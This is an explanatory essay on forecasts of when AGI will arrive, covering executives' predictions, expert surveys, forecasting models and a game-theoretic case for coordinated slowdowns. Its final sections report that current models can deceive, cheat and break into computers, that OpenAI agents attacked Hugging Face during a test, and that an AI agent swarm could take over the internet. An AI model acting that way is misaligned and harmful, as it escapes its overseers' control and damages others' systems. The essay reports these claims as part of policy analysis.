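Some of these people would give different dates even if they agreed about how the technology will develop, because they define AGI differently. Altman has said he wishes everyone would agree that the world has "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis replied "absolutely not" when Kantrowitz put this to him at Davos, and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. His standard for AGI is a system that could invent a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, as well as do everything else that people can do. No single person has ever met all of that standard.

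Altman told TIME that Astra would be the first model to invent something really new and important, and that this was characteristic of AGI. One such invention might be enough for Altman, but it would leave most of Hassabis's list unfinished. So Altman's date of 2026 and Hassabis's of 2028 or 2029 could both be right.

Hassabis has proposed a more exact version of his standard, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing would be extraordinary, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text existed to train on by 1911 and nearly every physicist at the time also failed to find the theory.

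Reporters sometimes add to the confusion by treating superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. In February 2026 Altman told a summit in India that superintelligence could be two years away, and NDTV reported that he believed AGI could come as early as 2028. Six months later he expected AGI by the end of 2026. He may have changed his mind, but it is at least as likely that he meant superintelligence the first time and AGI the second.

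Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Marcus says he shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, but unlike Hassabis, he doesn't expect AGI this decade.

### Present methods and faster research

People also disagree about how much remains to be invented. Brockman told Big Technology that text models would go all the way to AGI. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far they can go and had "line of sight" to AGI. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. But he was sure that large models of the present kind would be a key part of it, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

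LeCun argued at Davos that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy". He said systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere. He complained that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". His view implies that spending more on LLMs won't make AGI arrive sooner, but it doesn't imply a particular date.

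It is much harder to predict when AGI will arrive if it needs a breakthrough. Someone who believes that scaling is enough can extend a trend, while someone who thinks a new idea is needed has to guess when somebody will have it. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, and researchers working on both at once have a 20% chance of making each one in any year. If the two are independent, the chance of having both within three years is about 24%. Raising that to 50% would require a chance of about 34% a year for each. If Hassabis still thinks two breakthroughs are missing, a range of two to three years requires a good deal of optimism, though he may have good reasons for it.

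Amodei's loop could bring AGI sooner, and forecasters who disagree about how much research will speed up can give different dates even if they agree on the definition of AGI, the missing pieces and the difficulty of each. For example, two forecasters might both think AGI needs ten more years of research at today's pace. One expects that pace to continue and says ten years, while the other expects it to double every year and says three, because those three years would contain slightly more than ten years' worth of today's research. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic gives the shorter forecast some support, but that forecast requires the pace to keep doubling.

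### The kind of date

Even one person with one set of beliefs can honestly give several dates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2055. She can say that AGI could arrive by 2028, that she expects it around 2033, or that it might take until the 2050s. If three newspapers each print a different one of these statements, readers may think she has changed her mind.

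Altman's August prediction was about a system inside OpenAI, which the public might not see for months and outsiders could not check in the meantime. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, told TIME that OpenAI was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that this is an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists for measuring it. The percentage is also a poor guide to timing, because the remaining 20% may be the hardest part. If it is continual learning, it could take longer than everything before it.

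Brockman has described AGI as arriving gradually, which makes any single date misleading. In 2025 he called it a "continuous process" and an important milestone but not the end (Fortune, 2025). At Astra's release he told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted (Fortune, 2026). He said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Constantin (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The headline isn't wrong, since Brockman also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but it leaves out the doubt about whether AGI has a moment of arrival.

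### Commercial interest

OpenAI has an obvious reason to say that AGI is close. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that OpenAI had no business model before it released DALL-E and ChatGPT, and that its leaders believed AGI would solve this problem. The promise of AGI attracted investors before OpenAI had much to sell. Altman also made his statements of November and December 2026 at events where OpenAI was announcing deals, in November with the Abu Dhabi oil company Adnoc and the technology group G42, and in December with Amazon. For a time, AGI had a legal role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI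 might as well use it.

The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing the alternative he says the industry needs, so investors have more reason to back him if LLMs are a dead end. Mensch, who dismisses talk of AGI, runs a company that competes with OpenAI for customers. Marcus has spent years telling people that scaling will fail, and he asks readers to subscribe to his newsletter in the same post as his forecast. All three would lose something by dropping their scepticism, although Marcus has far less money at stake than OpenAI.

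However, people's financial interests are a poor guide to what they say about AGI. In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who now invests in technology, predicted AGI within three to five years. By August, Fortune reports, he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI because it distracted from building useful technology. His investments had presumably changed little in those four months. That summer Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", but a year later he was promising it by around Christmas. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI business, could have gained from declaring in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he said it had not.

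A forecaster's motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false, just as a drug company's profits don't show that its drug doesn't work. Both sides have something to sell, so discounting everyone with an interest would exclude almost everyone who builds these systems, and it would bring us no closer to knowing when AGI will arrive.

### Predictions that have fallen due

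Musk's 2024 prediction is the clearest failure. "Next year" meant 2025, and his two-year limit expired during 2026. He defined AGI as smarter than the smartest human, and no system meets that standard on an ordinary reading. Astra is better at mathematics than nearly everyone, but if Forrester's assessment is right, it retains nothing when a run ends, unlike the smartest human. Musk did say "probably", so one miss doesn't prove that his reasoning was bad, but it does show that a confident early date from someone who runs an AI company can be wrong.

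Altman's predictions have done better, partly because they were more modest. In January 2025, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025). By the following January, according to Amodei, agents were writing the code at Anthropic and engineers were editing it. That counts as a success, but the prediction was easy to meet, since one useful agent at one company might have satisfied it.

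In October 2025 Altman predicted that AI systems would uncover new insights by 2026 and that robots would do practical work by 2027, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans* (2025). The prediction about robots is not yet due, but the one about new insights looks right. In November 2026 he said that 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, in about four days. The National could not immediately verify this, but a far smaller discovery would be enough to fulfill the prediction. He also said in the original talk that GPT-5 was already making "very small but real scientific breakthroughs", so by his own account the prediction had already begun to come true.

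Kantrowitz reports that in January 2025 Hassabis did not believe any laboratory would reach AGI that year. This cautious prediction was correct by Hassabis's definition of AGI.

Amodei's prediction about software engineers had not come true by July 2026, the early end of his range, but it has until January 2027. Models have improved enormously at programming, and Altman said in December that at the start of the year people were not yet widely using them to build entire applications. But Amodei's prediction covers *all* of what software engineers do. According to Naam's figures, OpenAI's models still fail at many short tasks that the company's own staff set, and METR found that AI at Anthropic was mostly assisting researchers. Nobody has run a test that covers the whole job, but models would have to improve remarkably within a few weeks for the prediction to come true.

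Amodei gave no probability, so it is impossible to say how badly he would have missed. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen would get a penalty of 0.81, while one who gave 30% would get 0.09. Amodei's "might" and "may" are compatible with either probability. Kahn's version would score much worse because it leaves out those hedges, but Amodei didn't use that wording.

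Several other predictions have not yet reached their deadlines. Amodei's prediction of Nobel-level ability runs to the end of 2027, and his broader one from January 2025 runs to about January 2028. Altman's internal AGI is due by the end of 2026, but he promised only a system that he himself would call AGI. He has already said that AGI is "sort of" here, so he could easily say that his prediction came true.

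The sceptics have made fewer predictions that can be checked. Neither Ng's "overhyped" nor LeCun's claim about LLMs has a deadline, though a language model that reached human-level intelligence would refute LeCun's claim. Marcus has been more specific. He has ruled out AGI this decade and, in a bet, named ten requirements for it. Forrester complains that several of them describe superintelligence. If Marcus wins because the requirements are so high, people who use a lower standard may reasonably say that AGI arrived anyway.

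## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Most AI researchers who answer surveys don't run an AI company, so they have less reason than Altman or Amodei to promote an early date for AGI. The organisers can also ask everyone the same question. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey, two ways of asking about roughly the same event produced dates 56 years apart.

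### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 researchers worked on it from the summer of 2024 and surveyed 475 people, 53% of them in North America. Van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, adds that 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

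This result is about a method and doesn't include a date, so someone like LeCun could agree with the 76% and still expect human-level AI. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline mentions only language models. "Current" meant the methods of 2024 and early 2025. Companies have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning and given their models better tools and memory, so a respondent could have been right about the earlier methods even if later ones reach AGI.

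A smaller poll from October 2026 shows that opinions about method and date are only loosely connected. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained to do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought present methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. But 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five.

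Those last three groups total 68 people, and 54 said a breakthrough was needed. There were only 103 respondents, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is too small to show that researchers view current methods more favorably than they did in the AAAI survey, especially since the two questions differ.

### Every task or every occupation

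AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which was carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

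Survey respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years away. In the latest survey, that date was 2042, 18 years away.

AI Impacts instead asked some participants about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could take over every occupation (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports the dates forecast for this in the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

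| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict himself. But they came from the same pool of researchers, so the wording probably caused much of the gap. Portfolio reports that the team behind the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large. "Every task" may make people think of separate pieces of work for a computer, such as translating a page, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges, with all the awkward parts of their working day.

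Neither date better represents what researchers think, but the earlier one gets the publicity. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledges that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the occupation answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers. For 2024, averaging the probabilities would put the 50% date between 2042 and 2098.

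It also recommends showing how much individuals disagree, because an average can hide this. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, an estimate none of them held.

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from. Those people have seen the newest models, but they also have the most to gain from optimism. The survey answers are about two years old.

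### A demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

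For this wave, an AGI had to be commercially available and do two things:

- Outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in *every*, mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is stricter than the Expert level on Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires the 90th percentile on most tasks. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only an average diplomat would fail. (A footnote in the institute's own article gives another definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

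The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, and the article's own heading encourages this by giving a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But that date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By 2039 it is about 20%, and by 2065 about 60%, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give exactly what the median person would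 say about both together.)

The question also asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after AGI itself arrives. In an earlier LEAP question, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI at the end of 2030, then wrongly reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this mistake. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of that scenario winning a majority would be zero. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for a probability directly.

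Panellists think AI could matter a great deal without reaching AGI. Experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to electricity's.

### Forecasts that change with the news

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Here too, forecasts for different definitions differ by several years.

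The median for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while Hassabis's estimate moved earlier. A median can move later even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic. If someone thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, her median is always about three years away. Each year that passes without the event moves her date a year later, even though her view of the technology hasn't changed. If a forecast date moves later by less than the time that has passed, the expected wait has become shorter.

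The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was only Kokotajlo's single most likely year, though people often treat it as the group's prediction. His median had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had later medians. The most likely year can come before the median because many later years, each less likely, can together hold more than half the probability.

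The group gives dates for more specific milestones than AGI. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because the group now expected research to speed up less before then. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

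The forecast dates soon began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Based on new METR data, he now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, growing from one year to three takes a little over six months, so lowering the requirement moved his date about half a year earlier.

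By August the group was openly worried about this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which made their dates slightly earlier.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), infer from METR's subsequent report on Anthropic that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. They kept the model but discarded the runs that didn't match the new figure, and the remaining runs gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between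 July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Discarding the runs that don't match the evidence is a reasonable way to update a basically sound model. But when something happens that was very unlikely under the model, the model may be wrong. The forecasters acknowledge this and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it failed. They also rely heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for a single company.

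In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Different definitions explain little of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts. AI that can automate all white-collar work seems at least as hard to achieve as AGI as the panel defines it. Yet the project gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably disagreement about how quickly AI can speed up its own development and how soon that would change other kinds of work.

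### How accurate the groups have been

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself. The median dates in these surveys are all still in the future, so they can't yet be checked. Some individual predictions, such as Good's, have already failed, but one person's mistake is weak evidence about a group's accuracy. The best available test is how well groups have predicted smaller steps.

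The LEAP panel did badly on one of its forecasts almost immediately. At the start of the 2026 wave, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase predicted for the year.

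The same experts' median forecast for when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The estimates that Naam compared with OpenAI's internal data imply a horizon of nearly nine hours for the newest models. If these estimates are right, AI has already passed eight hours, but they depend on an extrapolation that METR can't yet check.

Forecasts from an earlier tournament run by the institute also look too cautious in hindsight. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and 20.5% by 2050. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply a little over 40% by 2050. The questions differ, so the two figures for 2050 aren't strictly comparable, but people with good forecasting records seem to have changed their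 minds a great deal in less than four years.

Other forecasts are harder to judge. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites experts and superforecasters who in August 2025 gave an 8% to 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would triple by 2029. METR found a doubling at Anthropic, but it measured something different, and the forecast still has more than two years to run.

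In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of these experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. If mathematicians confirm Altman's claim that OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in 2026, the forecasts of 30% or less will look much too pessimistic, and the median forecast will look better.

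Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about AGI, since Naam's figures suggest that models do far worse in everyday work than on METR's tasks. For example, a panellist could have been badly wrong about METR's chart because she underestimated how well companies would train models for such tasks, but still be right that an AI diplomat is decades away.

The direction of the revisions gives some reason to expect earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five kinds of forecaster it compares have shortened their estimates in recent years. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people have been slow to absorb the evidence. But AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 before moving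 them earlier in 2026. 80,000 Hours considers none of the five groups especially reliable and concludes that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

### Belief and inevitability

Surveys measure what people believe, and even unanimous belief wouldn't make AGI inevitable. The respondents in these surveys are far from unanimous, and they don't claim certainty. A forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2042 means it is equally likely not to exist by then.

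Most of the forecasts also assume that nobody stops the research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives dates on the condition that science continues undisrupted, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. These dates are therefore evidence about conditional inevitability, but they can't support strong inevitability.

The LEAP question comes closer to testing the stronger claim, because its 80% has no such condition. The remaining 20% covers every way in which the panel might not agree that AGI exists by 2100, including a ban, a collapse of civilisation and an unsolved technical problem. Very few researchers seem to think AGI is impossible. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% said that nobody could build it. But the median LEAP expert gives a one-in-five chance that AGI, on a demanding definition, won't arrive this century, which is too much doubt to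 call it inevitable.

Researchers who expect AGI don't necessarily want to hurry towards it. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI. Some of the 77% may still want AGI, since respondents had to choose between the two. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. AI researchers have no special expertise on whether governments and companies could slow development, which is a political question.

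## Whether people could choose not to build it

Most forecasts of AGI assume that nobody stops the research. Company leaders usually defend this assumption by pointing to competition. They argue that if one company holds back, a rival will go ahead, and if every American company does, China will, so holding back changes who builds AGI but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic made the national version of this argument in an essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, writing, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

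In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, rather than concluding that nobody can slow down. They wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Whether a joint slowdown could work depends largely on what a competitor would gain by going ahead while the others held back.

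### A game with two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. The numbers below, which are invented, show how good each outcome is for A, and B's numbers mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A if AGI is a prize | Value to A if a rushed AGI endangers its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
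| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |

If AGI is a prize, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who make the competition argument assume that developers of AGI are in one.

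The last column differs only in the value of winning alone, which could be 2 instead of 4 if an AGI built in a hurry might escape its maker's control. A now does best by matching B's choice, whether B holds back or races. This is an assurance game, in which it is stable for both laboratories to hold back or for both to race, because neither gains by changing its choice alone.

In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better by holding back whenever p is above one half. An inspector who raised p from 40% to 80% would therefore change A's best choice from racing to holding back without changing anyone's payoffs.

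Inspection can sometimes make restraint stable in the prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose the laboratories have agreed to hold back, and inspectors would catch cheating half the time, early enough for the other laboratory to start racing as well. A laboratory that cheated would get 4 if it escaped notice and 1 if it was caught, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, catching more than a third of cheating is enough to make it a losing choice. But if a few weeks' lead were enough to win permanently, discovering the cheating a month later would be useless.

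If AGI is dangerous enough, it makes no sense to race a rival who is also racing. Suppose A and B would cut so many corners in a race that racing each other was worth −1 to each, while winning alone was still worth 2. A should then hold back even if it is sure that B will race. Katja Grace of AI Impacts raised this kind of possibility in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, where she questioned whether AI is an arms race at all.

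### Which game the companies are playing

Whether people could choose not to build AGI depends partly on how much the winner gains. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, because they will use the advantage for strategic gain. That belief is the reason for the 4 in the table. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the loser catches up within a year, coming first is worth much less, unless AI that improves itself can turn a few months into a permanent lead.

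Company leaders also disagree about how dangerous winning would be for the winner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. A leader who believes that about his own products is probably playing the assurance game. One who thinks his engineers have the risks under control mostly sees the benefits of winning. Two companies can therefore face the same facts and play different games, because people act on the payoffs they believe in.

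Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They make verification central because the two sides don't trust each other. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. A better algorithm might exist only in a few researchers' heads, so the research ban would be much harder to police.

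Companies also know little about one another. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the terms of the game, it doesn't know p. The company has started to publish perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared yardstick. But according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

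There are also more than two players. If five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five kept it would be only about 59%. A law that bound them all would help, and companies may need one anyway. UA.News points out that rivals who agreed among themselves to slow down might be forming an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

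### Why technology can look unstoppable

People usually use the term "technological determinism" as a criticism. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that critics usually fault determinists for treating technology as though it developed by itself, when people shape it at every stage. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

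The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered determinists a better defence in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, arguing that economic and military competition can push societies along much the same path, whatever their members would prefer. A country that refuses a powerful technology may lose a war or a market to one that adopts it, or it may change its mind to avoid losing. Every country is free to refuse, but after a century or two, most of those that survive have adopted the technology. It then looks as if technology followed its own logic, even though people decided each step.

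After Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, for example, its rulers let the production of firearms shrink. They could do this safely for two hundred years because nobody was threatening them. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army and the industry to supply it.

Dafoe's mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real advantage, competition is fierce, and the competitors cannot restrain one another. AGI seems to meet the first two conditions, but it is less clear whether it meets the third, since only a handful of organisations are near the front and governments have power over all of them. Competitive selection also favours technologies that help their owners, so it gives no reason to expect one that ruins its builders to spread. Dafoe also thought determinism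 more convincing over long periods and across whole societies than at smaller scales. His argument therefore gives much more support to the claim that a useful and controllable AGI would be hard to hold back for centuries than to the claim that a particular company has to build one by 2028.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's essay lists technologies that people have slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and several kinds of weapon.

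Human reproductive cloning may be the best example. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and three decades later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Many countries ban the practice, but no binding global treaty does. Gene editing of embryos has a similar history, with one famous exception. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace finds it striking that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to avoid it.

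Supersonic passenger flight is weaker evidence, though people often mention it. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, when airlines gave it up. It was noisy and expensive to run, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. This shows that people can abandon a technology that works. But they abandoned it mostly because it lost money, so it is little evidence that they would abandon one that investors expect to make trillions. The decision wasn't permanent either, since in 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

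Weapons are the case that best fits the competition argument, because rival states had strong reasons to suspect each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapon without providing for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme, which shows what can happen when nobody checks. Most other countries seem to have kept their word, perhaps because germs spread unpredictably and can infect the side that releases them, which makes them poor weapons. If so, these countries held back because cheating would have gained them little, as in the assurance game.

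AGI might be harder to hold back than any of these. Cloning a person would bring little besides notoriety, while AGI promises money and military power. Violations of a cloning ban are also easy to define, because a doctor either has or hasn't implanted a cloned embryo. AI improves by degrees, and each step towards AGI is also a better product that customers want now. A thief can also copy a trained model, which isn't possible with a supersonic airliner. Lists like Grace's leave out the technologies that people tried to stop and couldn't, so they show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

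The comparison also has some merit. Countries gave up a lot of cheap energy when they turned against nuclear power, so people do sometimes hold back from technologies they want. Training a leading AI model also takes far more equipment than cloning a mammal, so a laboratory doing it is easier to find.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could commit to only the first of these on its own. He thinks the evaluators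 would make any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so he believes studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

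Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, lists Altman, Musk and Hassabis among those who agreed with Amodei. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should make its own models safe, and that legal liability already gave it enough reason to. Huang said market forces would be enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed a deliberate pace but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling it.

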